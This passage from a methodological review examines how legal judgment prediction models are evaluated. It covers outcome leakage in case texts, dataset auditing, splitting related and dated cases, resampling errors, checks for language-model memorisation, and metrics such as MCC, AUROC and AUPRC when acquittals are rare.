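In one of the three experiments, a classifier trained only on the flagged phrases scored 56.07, which is better than the experts and not far below the full model, so the phrases are nearly sufficient on their own. When the researchers removed the phrases from the test claims only, the original model's score fell by 1.4 points, which means it had been using them. When they removed the phrases before training, the new model scored within 0.65 points of the original. It could use other words that carried similar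 information.

### Does masking remove the leakage?

Watson and colleagues find the last result reassuring. They think models use shortcuts where they exist but can still learn something useful without them, so researchers can keep using judgments if they audit the texts first. That conclusion holds only if the 200 phrases include most of the leakage.

A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked DeepSeek's classifications on a sample of only 30 phrases, ten from each of its categories. Each judged the phrases without knowing how DeepSeek had classified them. Counting both kinds of leakage as one, the reviewers agreed with each other on 73% (22 phrases). DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. Coin tosses would agree with DeepSeek about half the time, so the professor's result is no better than chance. Because the sample is so small, the professor's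 53% is also uncertain, and a larger sample of the same kind might well give anything from 36% to 70%.

Watson and colleagues reply that their experiments need good coverage of the strongest cues more than perfect precision. But the check tested coverage least, because only ten of the 30 phrases came from the 4,800 that DeepSeek had classified as harmless. Even if both reviewers had found all ten harmless, as many as a quarter of the 4,800 could still leak the outcome, at the 95% confidence level. If 5% did, a retrained model could still use 240 leaking phrases, more than the researchers removed.

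Some of the flagged phrases also don't seem to reveal the outcome. A claimant would use "unauthorised deduction from", one of the examples given for a predicted win, to describe unpaid wages when first making the claim. The phrase may predict success because such claims often succeed. In the phrases-only test, mistakenly flagging such phrases makes leakage look more predictive than it is.

The human labels have a similar weakness. Watson and colleagues describe the clean claims as free of both explicit and implicit leakage, but they told annotators to choose "none" if neither text explicitly stated the outcome. The annotators also had only about a minute and a half per claim. A summary full of findings like "the tribunal preferred the manager's account" could have been labelled clean.

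A rough calculation suggests that the 200 phrases carry information even in the 839 supposedly clean claims. Suppose they carried information only in the 289 leaky claims, and the classifier trained on the phrases got all of those claims right. It would have to guess on the other 839. If both groups had the same mix of outcomes, its macro-F1 would average no more than about 54, however it guessed. The real classifier scored 56.07, and it is unlikely to have been perfect on the leaky claims. The annotators may have missed leaks in the supposedly clean claims, or some of the phrases may reflect legitimate information such as the type of claim.

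The differences between the experiments are also small. With 1,128 test claims, an accuracy score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing models on the same claims reduces the noise, but a gap of 0.65 points is still too small to support a firm conclusion. Masking phrases also does not correct for selection, since a model wrote the summaries from decisions in which the tribunal had already chosen the relevant facts. The experiment shows that the classifier does not need those 200 phrases, but it may still rely on knowledge of the outcome, so the score of 61.62 does not estimate how well it would forecast a pending claim.

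### French custody rulings with the decision removed

People can also remove the leaks by hand. Vaudaux, Bazzoli and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrained Language Models v. Court Ruling Predictions*, collected 987 rulings in which French courts of appeal decided where the children of separated parents should live. The courts placed the children with the mother in half the rulings, with the father in 33%, and with each parent in turn in 17%.

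These rulings have no section titles, and judges scatter facts, reasons and hints of the decision throughout the text. Two law professors, a postdoctoral researcher and a law graduate student therefore labelled every segment as fact, prior judgment, reason, decision or irrelevant. The team then trained classifiers on different combinations. The accuracies were:

| Input | Best word-count model | FlauBERT | CamemBERT | JuriBERT |
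|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and reasons | 57% | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Facts, reasons and prior judgment | 56% | 48% | 49% | 55% |
| Decision | 89% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| Decision and prior judgment | 74% | 95% | 92% | 96% |

The last three columns show French BERT-type encoders, one of which, JuriBERT, was trained only on legal texts. All three could identify a decision stated in the text, especially when they also had the prior judgment, because an appeal court sometimes says only that it confirms the earlier ruling. Without the decision in the text, they did little better than always answering "mother", which would be right 50% of the time.

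When Vaudaux and colleagues gave lawyers and laypeople the facts and reasons from 100 custody rulings, both groups identified the result correctly in 89% to 96% of them. The texts therefore contained enough information to identify the result, but the classifiers failed to do so.

However, the people did not predict the ruling from the facts. The court's reasons explain the decision that follows, so they leak by the definition used here. In several rulings, the segments labelled as facts contained only the names and birth dates of the family. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted these rulings from material available before the appeal. Some hints of the decision may also have survived, because only one person labelled each document and nobody measured how consistent the labels were.

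A classifier can score low even when the case texts leak the outcome badly. The French classifiers had about 670 rulings to learn from, with documents averaging 1,095 tokens. The tribunal classifiers had 32,030 short claims and reached most of their full score using just 200 phrases. Whether a leak raises the score depends on the model and the amount of training data, so a leak that has no visible effect on one model's score may raise a stronger model's.

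### How to audit a dataset

The studies above suggest an order of work for dealing with leaks in the text and fields of a case. Leaks between training and test sets, and a language model's memory of published cases, need separate checks.

1. **Date every input field.** For each one, record who produced it, when, and whether that person knew the result. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, did this for 102,721 US civil cases. They excluded the filing that records the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They also computed each judge's and law firm's win rate only from cases resolved before the new case began, since a rate taken over the whole dataset would include the case the model has to predict. Sorting inputs by type is less safe. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) limits its input for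 Indian cases to things a court has before it decides, such as facts, statutes, precedents and arguments. If the wording of those facts comes from the judgment, it still dates from after the decision.

2. **Strip the reasoning and the disposition.** Section headings are not a reliable guide, so people with legal training should label individual segments, with two of them labelling a shared sample to show how often they disagree. In criminal cases the disposition includes the sentence and any order about costs. A field for the length of imprisonment identifies the convictions even when it is the only field left.

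3. **Train a classifier on the suspect phrases alone.** If it comes close to the full model, the full model's score needs another explanation before anyone credits it to the facts. Lawyers should also check a large random sample of the phrases that nobody flagged. If they check 300 and find no leaks, the true share is probably below 1%, which would be fewer than 50 phrases in a vocabulary of 5,000.

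4. **Compare clean and leaky cases.** Annotators should look for implied outcomes as well as stated ones. The comparison should give the error rates for acquittals and convictions separately, because a leak may affect only one of them. A stock phrase that appears only in acquittals, for instance, lowers the false guilty rate and can make a model look attentive to the defence.

5. **Mask the suspect phrases and retrain.** Overlapping phrases have to go too. If "claimant failed to" disappears but "failed to establish" stays, the model has lost very little. Any fall in the score shows only the effect of the leaks that the auditors found and the model could not replace, so a small fall is not a clean bill of health. A new model needs a new test.

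6. **Obtain documents from before the decision where possible.** Medvedeva and McBride accept that judgments can help to train a model, provided the test uses only material from before the decision. A few hundred such documents can therefore be useful even if there are too few for training. An indictment meets the requirement on dates, although it presents the prosecution's version of the facts. The most dependable test, in their view, is to collect data on pending cases and wait for the courts to rule. Lera and colleagues used dated filings from cases that had already ended, which is quicker. Their model had to choose between a win for the plaintiff, a loss and a settlement, and 61% of its forecasts were correct, against 45% for always predicting a settlement. Among cases of similar length, the forecasts grew no more certain as filings accumulated. If the later filings had been giving away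 the result, the forecasts should have sharpened towards the end.

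## Splitting cases and ruling out memory

Even when the texts in a dataset don't hint at the outcome, a classifier's score can be inflated if its training data included the test cases or very similar ones. Researchers often split their cases at random, which is a problem because court cases are often related. They share defendants, facts, judges and whole paragraphs, and the law they apply changes over the years.

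### Keeping related cases together

Suppose a court tries three men for one robbery and convicts them all. The judgment describes the facts once, but a dataset with a row per defendant repeats them three times. If two rows land in the training set and one in the test set, the classifier can get the third right just by matching the facts and copying the verdict. To prevent this, researchers can give each group of related cases an identifier and assign whole groups to training or testing. Watson and colleagues did this with their tribunal claims, which average 2.5 per judgment. Claims from the same judgment share one summary of the facts.

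Appeals belong in the same family as the trial because appeal courts usually restate the facts. Docket numbers will link most appeals to their trials. Near-duplicates are harder to find, for example when a judge copies most of the text from one shoplifting case to the next. Searching for long passages shared by two facts sections will catch many of these.

If researchers ignore families when splitting cases, the score rises, sometimes by a lot. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) gives an example from medicine, predicting whether cancer trials would run to completion. A word-count model reached an AUROC of 0.667 when Fezzi split the trials at random. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly drawn case of one outcome above a randomly drawn case of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) Other splits, one of which kept all trials from the same drug programme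 together, gave 0.580 to 0.597, which cut the model's margin over chance roughly in half.

Memorisation can also make a classifier wrong about a co-defendant. If the court acquitted the third man because he had only lent the others his car, a classifier that has memorised the facts from the others' convictions will label him guilty too. Since most co-defendants share a verdict, splitting them between training and test data can raise overall accuracy while adding false convictions. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) reports that the dataset leaves out cases with several defendants. This avoids the problem but also removes real cases in which nearly the same facts led to different verdicts.

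### Training on earlier cases and testing on later ones

In practice, a classifier predicts cases that are later than all of its training data. Under a random split, it may be trained on cases from 2022 and tested on cases from 2015, so its training data already includes the vocabulary and case law of later years. Even trivial changes in wording matter. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) examines news headlines in which "US" largely replaced "U.S." over time, and moving the training data five years into the past caused a big drop in performance.

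Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023), in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning Prediction Research*, measured the effect on European human rights cases about Article 6, the right to a fair trial. For each year from 1979 to 2022, they trained one set of models on all earlier cases and another on an equally large random sample from before and after that year. Both sets then predicted that year's cases from the facts section. The training sets contained equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The table gives the average MCC (0 is chance, 1 is perfect):

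| Model | 1979–2022, random | 1979–2022, past only | 2000–2022, random | 2000–2022, past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.353 | 0.350 |
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.294 | 0.321 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.211 | 0.134 | 0.334 | 0.302 |
| BERT | 0.218 | 0.082 | 0.267 | 0.263 |

Steging and colleagues conclude that it is harder to learn from past cases than from a random sample. Results over the full period support this for three of the four models, but the early years had few cases and the scores for those years fluctuated a lot. From 2000 on, the average difference across the four models is only 0.003, and naive Bayes did better with past cases.

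That doesn't make an ordinary random split safe. The random samples contained no cases from the test year, so related judgments from that year could not appear in both the training and test sets, as they can with an ordinary random split.

Steging and colleagues also varied how far back the training data went, from 5 to 35 years, and tested on cases from 2013 to 2022. The support vector machine scored between 0.374 and 0.399. BERT ranged from 0.275 to 0.343 with no clear trend. They infer that the interpretation of Article 6 was stable enough for prediction. The results could also reflect stable stock wording, since the facts came from the Court's finished judgments.

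Other legal tasks show larger effects. *EUROPA* (2024) reports that a model generating keyphrases for EU court judgments scored 14.1 F1 points higher on a random split than on a chronological one. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studies Ukrainian decisions from three periods shaped by geopolitical disruption and cautions that performance may decline differently in countries without such shocks. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect for the court they are studying.

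*ChronosLex* (2024) recommends testing on successive periods, because unusual events may fall mostly on one side of a single fixed split and make the results misleading. H-BERT's scores, for example, collapsed between 2019 and 2020, so testing on 2019 alone would have given a very different impression of the model than testing on 2020 alone.

Splitting cases by date also doesn't remove the need to group related ones. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting compensation awards, uses the earliest 70% of judgments for training, the next 10% for choosing among models and the last 20% for testing. It orders judgments from the same day by their identifier, so two related judgments from one day could still end up in different sets. If related judgments fall on both sides of the boundary, the safest course is to drop the earlier ones from the training set. The exception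 is a tool for appeals, whose users would have the trial judgment anyway.

### New courts and new judges

Suppose two courts each tried 500 defendants, and one acquitted 10 while the other acquitted 100. A program that predicts verdicts using only a stock phrase that identifies the court would reach an AUROC of 0.73 on the pooled cases. It would score 0.5 within either court and do no better at a third.

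If the tool is meant for courts outside the training data, researchers should train on all courts but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each court. If it is meant for new judges, they should hold out every judgment that a given judge took part in, including panel judgments. Deleting the court's name is not enough because the text still contains the court's usual phrasing. A lower score on held-out courts may also come from a different mix of offences, so the comparison should cover the same charges where possible.

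If the tool will be used only in the courts that supplied its training data, the model may legitimately use those courts' past acquittal rates, since they are known before each new case. The pooled score still needs a breakdown by court, because it doesn't show whether the model can distinguish acquitted from convicted defendants within a court or only courts with high acquittal rates from courts with low ones.

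### Balancing, selecting and tuning inside the training data

Because acquittals are rare, researchers often add more of them before training, most simply by duplicating existing ones. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same acquittal end up in both the training and test sets.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 defendants, 50 of whom were acquitted. A researcher duplicates each acquittal until there are 19 copies, so that there are 950 acquittals and 950 convictions, and then randomly splits the 1,900 rows into halves. The chance that all 19 copies of a given acquittal land in the same half is below one in 200,000. A program that has learned nothing about law could predict "acquittal" if a case's text is identical to that of an acquittal in its training half, and "conviction" otherwise.

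| | Copying before the split | Copying in the training half only |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 950 | 500 |
| Acquittals among them | about 475 | about 25 |
| Acquittals found | all | none |
| False guilty rate | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | about 95% |

The distortion mostly affects the false guilty rate, which should measure whether a classifier can detect innocence. A test set with far more acquittals than the original data is a warning sign.

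Researchers also use SMOTE, a method that creates artificial cases between a rare case and its nearest neighbours. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) explains that these cases, though not exact copies, correlate so strongly with originals in the test set that a classifier can score highly just by memorising them. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports that more than 20 studies of preterm birth had near-perfect scores that collapsed when the data were split before resampling. Of 71 studies of SMOTE methods that it reviews, 34 state that they resampled only the training data, 36 don't say whether they did, and one reports numbers that imply it resampled before the split.

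Class weighting is safer than SMOTE because it adds no rows. Instead, it makes each mistake on an acquittal count for more during training. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tests both methods in the same faulty order on data about telephone customers and finds inflated scores only with SMOTE.

Choosing features before the split causes a subtler error. If 5,000 phrases each occur in exactly two of the 1,000 cases and are unrelated to the verdict, about 12 of them will occur only in acquittals by chance. A researcher who searches the whole dataset for phrases typical of acquittals will keep these 12. After an even split, about half of them will occur once in training and once in testing, so the test results will seem to confirm a pattern that isn't there. If the researcher had searched only the training half, testing on the other half would have shown that most such phrases were accidents.

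Tuning on the test set has a similar effect. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have an underlying false guilty rate of 50%, and the test set contains 25 acquittals. Chance moves each measured rate by about 10 points, and the lowest of 20 independent results would average around 31%. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the apparent gain is usually smaller, but it is still due to chance. Researchers should compare versions on part of the training data and use the test set only once. The organisers of the CAIL2018 competition enforced this in its second stage by collecting 35,922 new documents after the participants had confirmed their final models.

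### Which cases reach the dataset

Changing how the data is split cannot correct for cases that are missing from both the training and test sets. Suppose the police refer 1,000 suspects to prosecutors, who drop 600 weak cases. Of the remaining 400 defendants, 300 plead guilty and 100 go to trial, where 20 are acquitted. The acquittal rate is 20% for trials and 5% for everyone charged. A classifier that is right about 80% of the trials and all of the guilty pleas scores 95% on the 400, although the outcomes of the pleas were never in doubt. If prosecutors used it to decide whom to charge, they would be applying it to many cases like the 600 they dropped, which never received a verdict.

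Higher courts select even more strictly. *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court cases* (Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski, 2025) reports that the US Supreme Court reviews only about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 cases filed each year. The European Court of Human Rights examines an application further only if it is admissible, as *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) notes. The court found a violation in 81.55% of the cases in the collection that Steging and colleagues used, but this rate covers only judged cases, so it is not an applicant's chance of success at the time of applying.

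Dataset builders add their own filters. CAIL2018 excludes rare categories and cases with several defendants, and Jeong and Lee's keyword search for Korean acquittals misses any that lack the keywords. A classifier can score well in every internal test on such data and still do worse in practice. Researchers can at least count the cases dropped at each stage and test on every case that one court decided over some period.

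Evaluators can also report results for unusual cases separately. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* reports separate results for 1,897 test cases that differ in structure from its reference group, and for 699 that meet a legal expert's criteria for difficulty. This helps evaluators assess classifiers on rare kinds of judgment, but not on disputes that never reached judgment.

### Cases a language model may have read

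A large language model comes with a training set that the researcher did not choose. It may include the judgment, an appeal or a newspaper report of the acquittal, in which case the model can recall the outcome instead of working it out. Machine-learning researchers call this contamination. (A model with web access could simply look the verdict up, so tests should switch that off.)

Ortega and colleagues' models sorted 8,419 Supreme Court decisions by topic, not by outcome, so the study is less direct evidence here than its title suggests. A DeepSeek model reached 82.4% accuracy with 15 topics, against 79.3% for the best BERT-type model, and the two were nearly level with 279 topics. Ortega and colleagues credit DeepSeek's result largely to how much text it can take in at once. They did not change the names in the decisions or compare decisions from before and after the training data ended,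 so the study does not show whether a model has memorized who won.

The usual check for memorization compares a model's performance on cases decided before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. If the model does worse on the later cases, researchers suspect it had memorized the earlier ones. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, a 2023 paper on Chinese criminal cases, uses a test set of cases from after 2022 because the training data of its language models ended in September 2021. Such a set may not be suitable for testing newer models, since their training data may include it.

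The relevant date is when the outcome first became known. In law, a newspaper may report a verdict long before the court publishes its judgment. In Fezzi, grouping the cancer trials by when their results appeared in the registry seemed to give a recent, unseen group, but nearly all of those trials had ended before the models' cutoffs. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, could give the exact registry number for 66% of them.

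### Why a fall after the cutoff is ambiguous

Fezzi then tested four language models on 136 trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after 1 December 2025, the cutoff of one of the models, GPT-5.5. AUROC ranged from 0.574 to 0.722, compared with 0.716 to 0.899 on the older trials. The models may have been unable to rely on memory, or the newer trials may have been harder. A drop on recent court cases would be similarly hard to interpret, because recently charged defendants whose cases are already over will include many who quickly pleaded guilty, and a new statute may have changed the law.

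To separate the explanations, Fezzi compared models with different cutoffs. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cutoff of June 2026, so it could have seen clinical trial outcomes that GPT-5.5 could not. If memory explained its advantage, its lead should be largest on those trials. Instead, the lead was 0.010 on those trials and 0.237 on later ones that neither model could have seen. But only 9 of the 43 later trials had been stopped, so this comparison is like evaluating a legal classifier on only nine acquittals.

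Scores that don't fall after a model's training cutoff don't rule out memory either. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models showed no fall after their cutoffs, and their scores rose by 2.2 points on average. But when the team asked models to fill in words blanked out of the abstracts of such papers, scores mostly fell after the cutoff, by up to 6.6 points.

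They also examined 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model, OLMo 2. A method for tracing answers back to training documents ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of the blanked-out abstracts but only 17.5% of the rewritten questions, even though the model was trained on the papers in both cases. Legal datasets that use machine-written summaries of judgments may hide contamination in the same way, because their wording no longer matches the training text.

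Chance is also the wrong baseline for testing whether a model has memorized outcomes. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the date of a quarter and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2%. A model whose training text ended in 2011 reached an AUROC of about 0.6 on quarters from 2012 on, although that text could not have contained the answers. They attribute such scores to assumptions about dates and eras. A model that has learned how often courts acquit on a given charge could likewise beat chance without having memorized any case.

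### Checks when the training data are secret

With an open model, researchers can search the training data for the judgments. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for central bank documents and found that the latest match dated from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. Developers of closed models don't allow such a search, but researchers can still test what a model recognises.

Evaluators can test whether a model remembers a case by removing the names and asking for the docket number. In Fezzi's version of this test, which used clinical trial designs, four models gave the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Asking a model whether it recognises a case is far less useful, because the models said yes for 89% to 99% of the trials. A model that can't give the docket number may still remember the outcome, so a wrong answer doesn't rule out memory.

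Another check is to give the model only the names and docket number and ask for the verdict. Evaluators should compare its score with that of a simple rule based on the charge, court and year, for the reason Arunkumar and colleagues give. In Fezzi's study, every model did almost as well with a trial's title and number as with its full description. When this happens, the score on full descriptions can't count as evidence that the model used the facts.

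Researchers can also replace the names and citations with invented ones. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, did this with passages from US judgments, where the model must choose which of five legal rulings a cited case stands for. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) repeats the test with ten newer or cheaper models. The best of them picked the right ruling in 74.4% of cases from the citation alone, against 20% by chance, so the models had memorized much of the case law. But invented names lowered their scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they mostly didn't depend on that memory.

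That is reassuring for this task, where the surrounding passage contains strong clues to the answer. A facts section may contain far fewer clues to the verdict, so memory could help more. Changing the names also leaves the events unchanged, and a model may recognise a notorious murder from them. *Commit or Abstain?* acknowledges that its checks can't rule out that the models saw the passages in training.

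Testing on pending cases, as Medvedeva and McBride recommend, also avoids memorized verdicts, although the model's training data may still include an earlier conviction in the same case. This kind of testing is slow, because a court that acquits 5% of defendants has to decide about 1,000 cases to supply 50 acquittals. The model may also change in the meantime. Between two of Fezzi's test runs, a few days apart in October 2026, Google replaced the model with a newer one under the same name, and the AUROC rose from 0.815 to 0.868.

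## Measuring performance when acquittals are rare

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 defendants, of whom the court convicted 950 and acquitted 50. Model A predicts conviction for everyone. Model B correctly predicts 30 of the 50 acquittals but also predicts acquittal for 95 defendants whom the court convicted.

| | A predicts conviction | A predicts acquittal | B predicts conviction | B predicts acquittal |
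|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court: conviction | 950 | 0 | 855 | 95 |
| Court: acquittal | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |

Model A is no help in finding acquittals, yet its accuracy is 95%, compared with 88.5% for Model B. Other metrics combine the same four counts differently, and most of them rank Model B above Model A.

### Metrics built from the four counts

The formulas below use CC for correct convictions, CA for correct acquittals, FC for false convictions (the court acquitted, the model predicted conviction) and FA for false acquittals.

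accuracy = (CC + CA) / (CC + CA + FC + FA)

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so in a test set of 950 convictions and 50 acquittals, it mostly reflects performance on the convictions. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes 50 mistakes on this set. It could have misclassified all of the acquittals or none of them, so its false guilty rate (the share of acquittals it predicts as convictions) could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

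false guilty rate = FC / (FC + CA)

false acquittal rate = FA / (FA + CC)

separation = 1 − false guilty rate − false acquittal rate

Model A has a false guilty rate of 100%, a false acquittal rate of 0% and a separation of 0. Model B has rates of 40% and 10% and a separation of 0.50. Statisticians call separation the Youden index. Balanced accuracy, another common metric, rescales it as (1 + separation) / 2. Model A's balanced accuracy is 0.50 and Model B's is 0.75.

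F1 combines precision and recall for one outcome. For acquittals, precision is the share of predicted acquittals that are correct, CA / (CA + FA), and recall is the share of actual acquittals that the model finds, CA / (CA + FC). F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 for acquittals = 2CA / (2CA + FA + FC)

The formula for convictions has CC in place of CA. Model B scores 0.34 for acquittals and 0.94 for convictions on the same 1,000 predictions, so a single F1 means little unless the paper states which verdict it treats as positive. Model A's F1 for convictions is 0.97, higher than B's. Steging and colleagues report that, on their human rights cases, a program that always predicted "violation" would have an accuracy of 81.55% and an F1 of 89.83%, which would beat the best published models.

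The macro-F1 is (0.97 + 0) / 2 = 0.49 for Model A and (0.94 + 0.34) / 2 = 0.64 for Model B. This ranks the models correctly, but programs that ignore the text do not all get the same macro-F1. Coin tosses would average about 0.37 on these defendants, and predicting acquittal for a random 5% of them would average about 0.50. Separation averages 0 for both of these random methods.

Micro-F1 pools the counts for both outcomes before calculating F1, and it equals accuracy when each case has exactly one outcome. It can be much higher than macro-F1. In the results Cui and colleagues list for predicting charges in CAIL-Long, a Chinese dataset, BERT has a micro-F1 of 94.8 and a macro-F1 of 68.2, probably because it does much worse on rare charges. Nearly all the classification metrics in their survey are accuracy, precision, recall or variants of F1. The metrics they list for each dataset don't include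 MCC or any measure of calibration.

The formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

MCC = (CC × CA − FC × FA) / √[(CC + FC)(CC + FA)(CA + FC)(CA + FA)]

Model B has an MCC of 0.33. For Model A the formula gives 0/0, which researchers count as 0. MCC is hard to interpret directly, but for any model better than chance it is the geometric mean of two simpler quantities. The first is separation, and the second is the precision for convictions plus the precision for acquittals, minus 1. For Model B these are 0.50 and 0.977 + 0.24 − 1 = 0.217, and √(0.50 × 0.217) = 0.33. A high MCC therefore requires both low error rates and trustworthy predictions.

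Steging and colleagues recommend MCC for every two-outcome test. The example of the program that always predicts "violation" supports this well, but two of their other arguments are weaker. One is that macro-F1 does not take true negatives into account, which is true only of the F1 for a single outcome. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for both outcomes, and the true negatives for one are the true positives for the other, so it uses all four counts.

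They also report that MCC ranked their four models differently from accuracy for most articles of the Convention, but this seems to come from an error in their results table. Half of the cases in each test were violations, so a better-than-chance model's MCC cannot fall below 2 × accuracy − 1. For Article 6, the table pairs an accuracy of 76.8% with an MCC of 0.311, below the minimum of 0.536. Shifting every MCC value by one column brings 39 of the 40 within about 0.01 of 2 × accuracy − 1, and the two rankings then agree almost entirely. MCC adds little on balanced data but is useful on test sets like the one above, where Model A has the higher accuracy.

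### The same model at a different base rate

Only 30 of Model B's 125 predicted acquittals are correct, which is 24%. That figure depends on the court as well as the model. Let a be the share of defendants whom the court acquits. The model correctly predicts acquittal for a fraction a × (1 − false guilty rate) of all defendants, and wrongly for a fraction (1 − a) × false acquittal rate. So

share of predicted acquittals that are correct = a(1 − FGR) / [a(1 − FGR) + (1 − a)FAR]

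where FGR and FAR are the false guilty and false acquittal rates. At a = 0.05 this is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.095) = 24%. At a = 0.5 it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86%.

The calculation is easier with odds. When Model B predicts acquittal, the odds of acquittal are multiplied by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. If the court acquits 1 defendant for every 19 it convicts, the odds become 6 to 19, a probability of 24%. If it acquits as many as it convicts, the odds become 6 to 1, or 86%. If it acquits one defendant in a hundred, the odds become 6 to 99, so about 94% of the predicted acquittals are wrong.

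| | Model A, 5% acquitted | Model B, 5% acquitted | Model B, 50% acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 88.5% | 75.0% |
| F1 for convictions | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| F1 for acquittals | 0 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| False guilty rate | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| False acquittal rate | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Separation | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predicted acquittals that are correct | none predicted | 24% | 86% |

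Model B is the same model in the last two columns, but its accuracy falls on the balanced set while its macro-F1 and MCC rise. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) likewise found in simulations that F1 and MCC changed with the base rate, while a metric built only from the two error rates did not. A model with an MCC of 0.52 on a dataset that is half acquittals may therefore be no better than one with 0.33 on an ordinary sample of court cases.

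Researchers who tested on a balanced set can still estimate precision for a real court by putting that court's acquittal rate into the formula. They have to assume that the two error rates would be the same in that court as on the test set. This is reasonable if they balanced the data by removing convictions at random, as Steging and colleagues did with violations, but doubtful if they found the acquittals by keyword search or took the convictions from a different kind of court.

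### What AUROC and precision-recall curves leave out

All of these metrics measure a model's performance at a single cut-off. If the model gives each defendant a probability of acquittal, researchers can move the cut-off and see how the errors change. The ROC curve plots the share of acquittals found against the false acquittal rate at every cut-off, and AUROC is the area under it. Pairing each of the 50 acquitted defendants with each of the 950 convicted ones gives 47,500 pairs. AUROC is also the share of these pairs in which the model gives the acquitted defendant the higher probability of acquittal, with ties counting half.

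Model B's counts give only one point on its ROC curve, where it finds 60% of acquittals at a false acquittal rate of 10%. Any AUROC from 0.54 to 0.96 is compatible with that point. If the model's scores for acquittals and convictions follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.86. The AUROC can be this high even though 76% of the model's predicted acquittals are wrong, because precision depends on the base rate of acquittals and AUROC does not.

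AUROC also depends only on how a model ranks the cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though nobody could then use those probabilities for decisions.

The precision-recall curve plots precision for acquittals against recall, the share of acquittals found. The area under the curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A model that ranks cases at random gets an AUPRC of about 0.05 here, which is the base rate of acquittals. If the researchers treat conviction as the positive outcome, random ranking gets 0.95, which is why *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, advises treating the rare class as positive. The curve makes no direct use of correctly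 predicted convictions, and it reflects both the model's ability and the base rate. Richardson and colleagues tried to remove the base rate from AUPRC by subtracting it, dividing by it and rescaling, but none of these worked because the base rate's effect depends on the model.

Researchers disagree about whether to report the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when one outcome is rare. Richardson and colleagues trace the dispute to a remark by Davis and Goadrich in 2006 that ROC curves can look too optimistic on skewed data. Saito and Rehmsmeier developed the argument in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015), and preferring AUPRC became common advice. Richardson and colleagues say this advice rests on a misreading of the two curves. In one of their simulations, the same point on the same ROC curve had a precision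 of 0.87 with one positive case for every nine negatives, and 0.39 with one for every 99. They conclude that the ROC curve describes the classifier independently of the base rate, while the precision-recall curve describes it on one particular dataset.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, went further and worked out how the two areas differ. With acquittal as the positive outcome, their result is

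AUROC = 1 − E[FAR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − a) × E[FAR(t) / S(t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen acquitted case, FAR(t) is the share of convicted cases that score above t, S(t) is the share of all cases that score above t, and E is the average over acquitted cases. Because S(t) is small near the top of the ranking, AUPRC gives mistakes there much more weight than mistakes lower down.

Average precision gives more weight to the top of a ranking than AUROC does. Suppose a classifier ranks 1,000 defendants, 50 of whom were acquitted, from most to least likely to be acquitted. If the first defendant was convicted and the second was acquitted, swapping them raises average precision by 0.01. Swapping the 45th acquittal, in place 501, with a conviction in place 500 raises average precision by less than 0.000004. Either swap raises AUROC by 1/47,500.

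AUPRC's extra weight on the top of the ranking is sensible if a defence office can review only the 20 cases most likely to end in acquittal, but it can also be unfair. McDermott and colleagues prove that if one group has a low enough rate of positive cases, and the model is calibrated for that group, the single correction that most improves AUPRC is in the other group. They also simulated groups with rates of 5% and 1% and improved a model step by step. Choosing each step by AUROC helped both groups about equally. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates but fitted the theory where the rates differed more. If courts acquit more often of assault than of shoplifting, a researcher who selects a model by AUPRC may likewise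 get one that ranks assault cases well and shoplifting cases badly.

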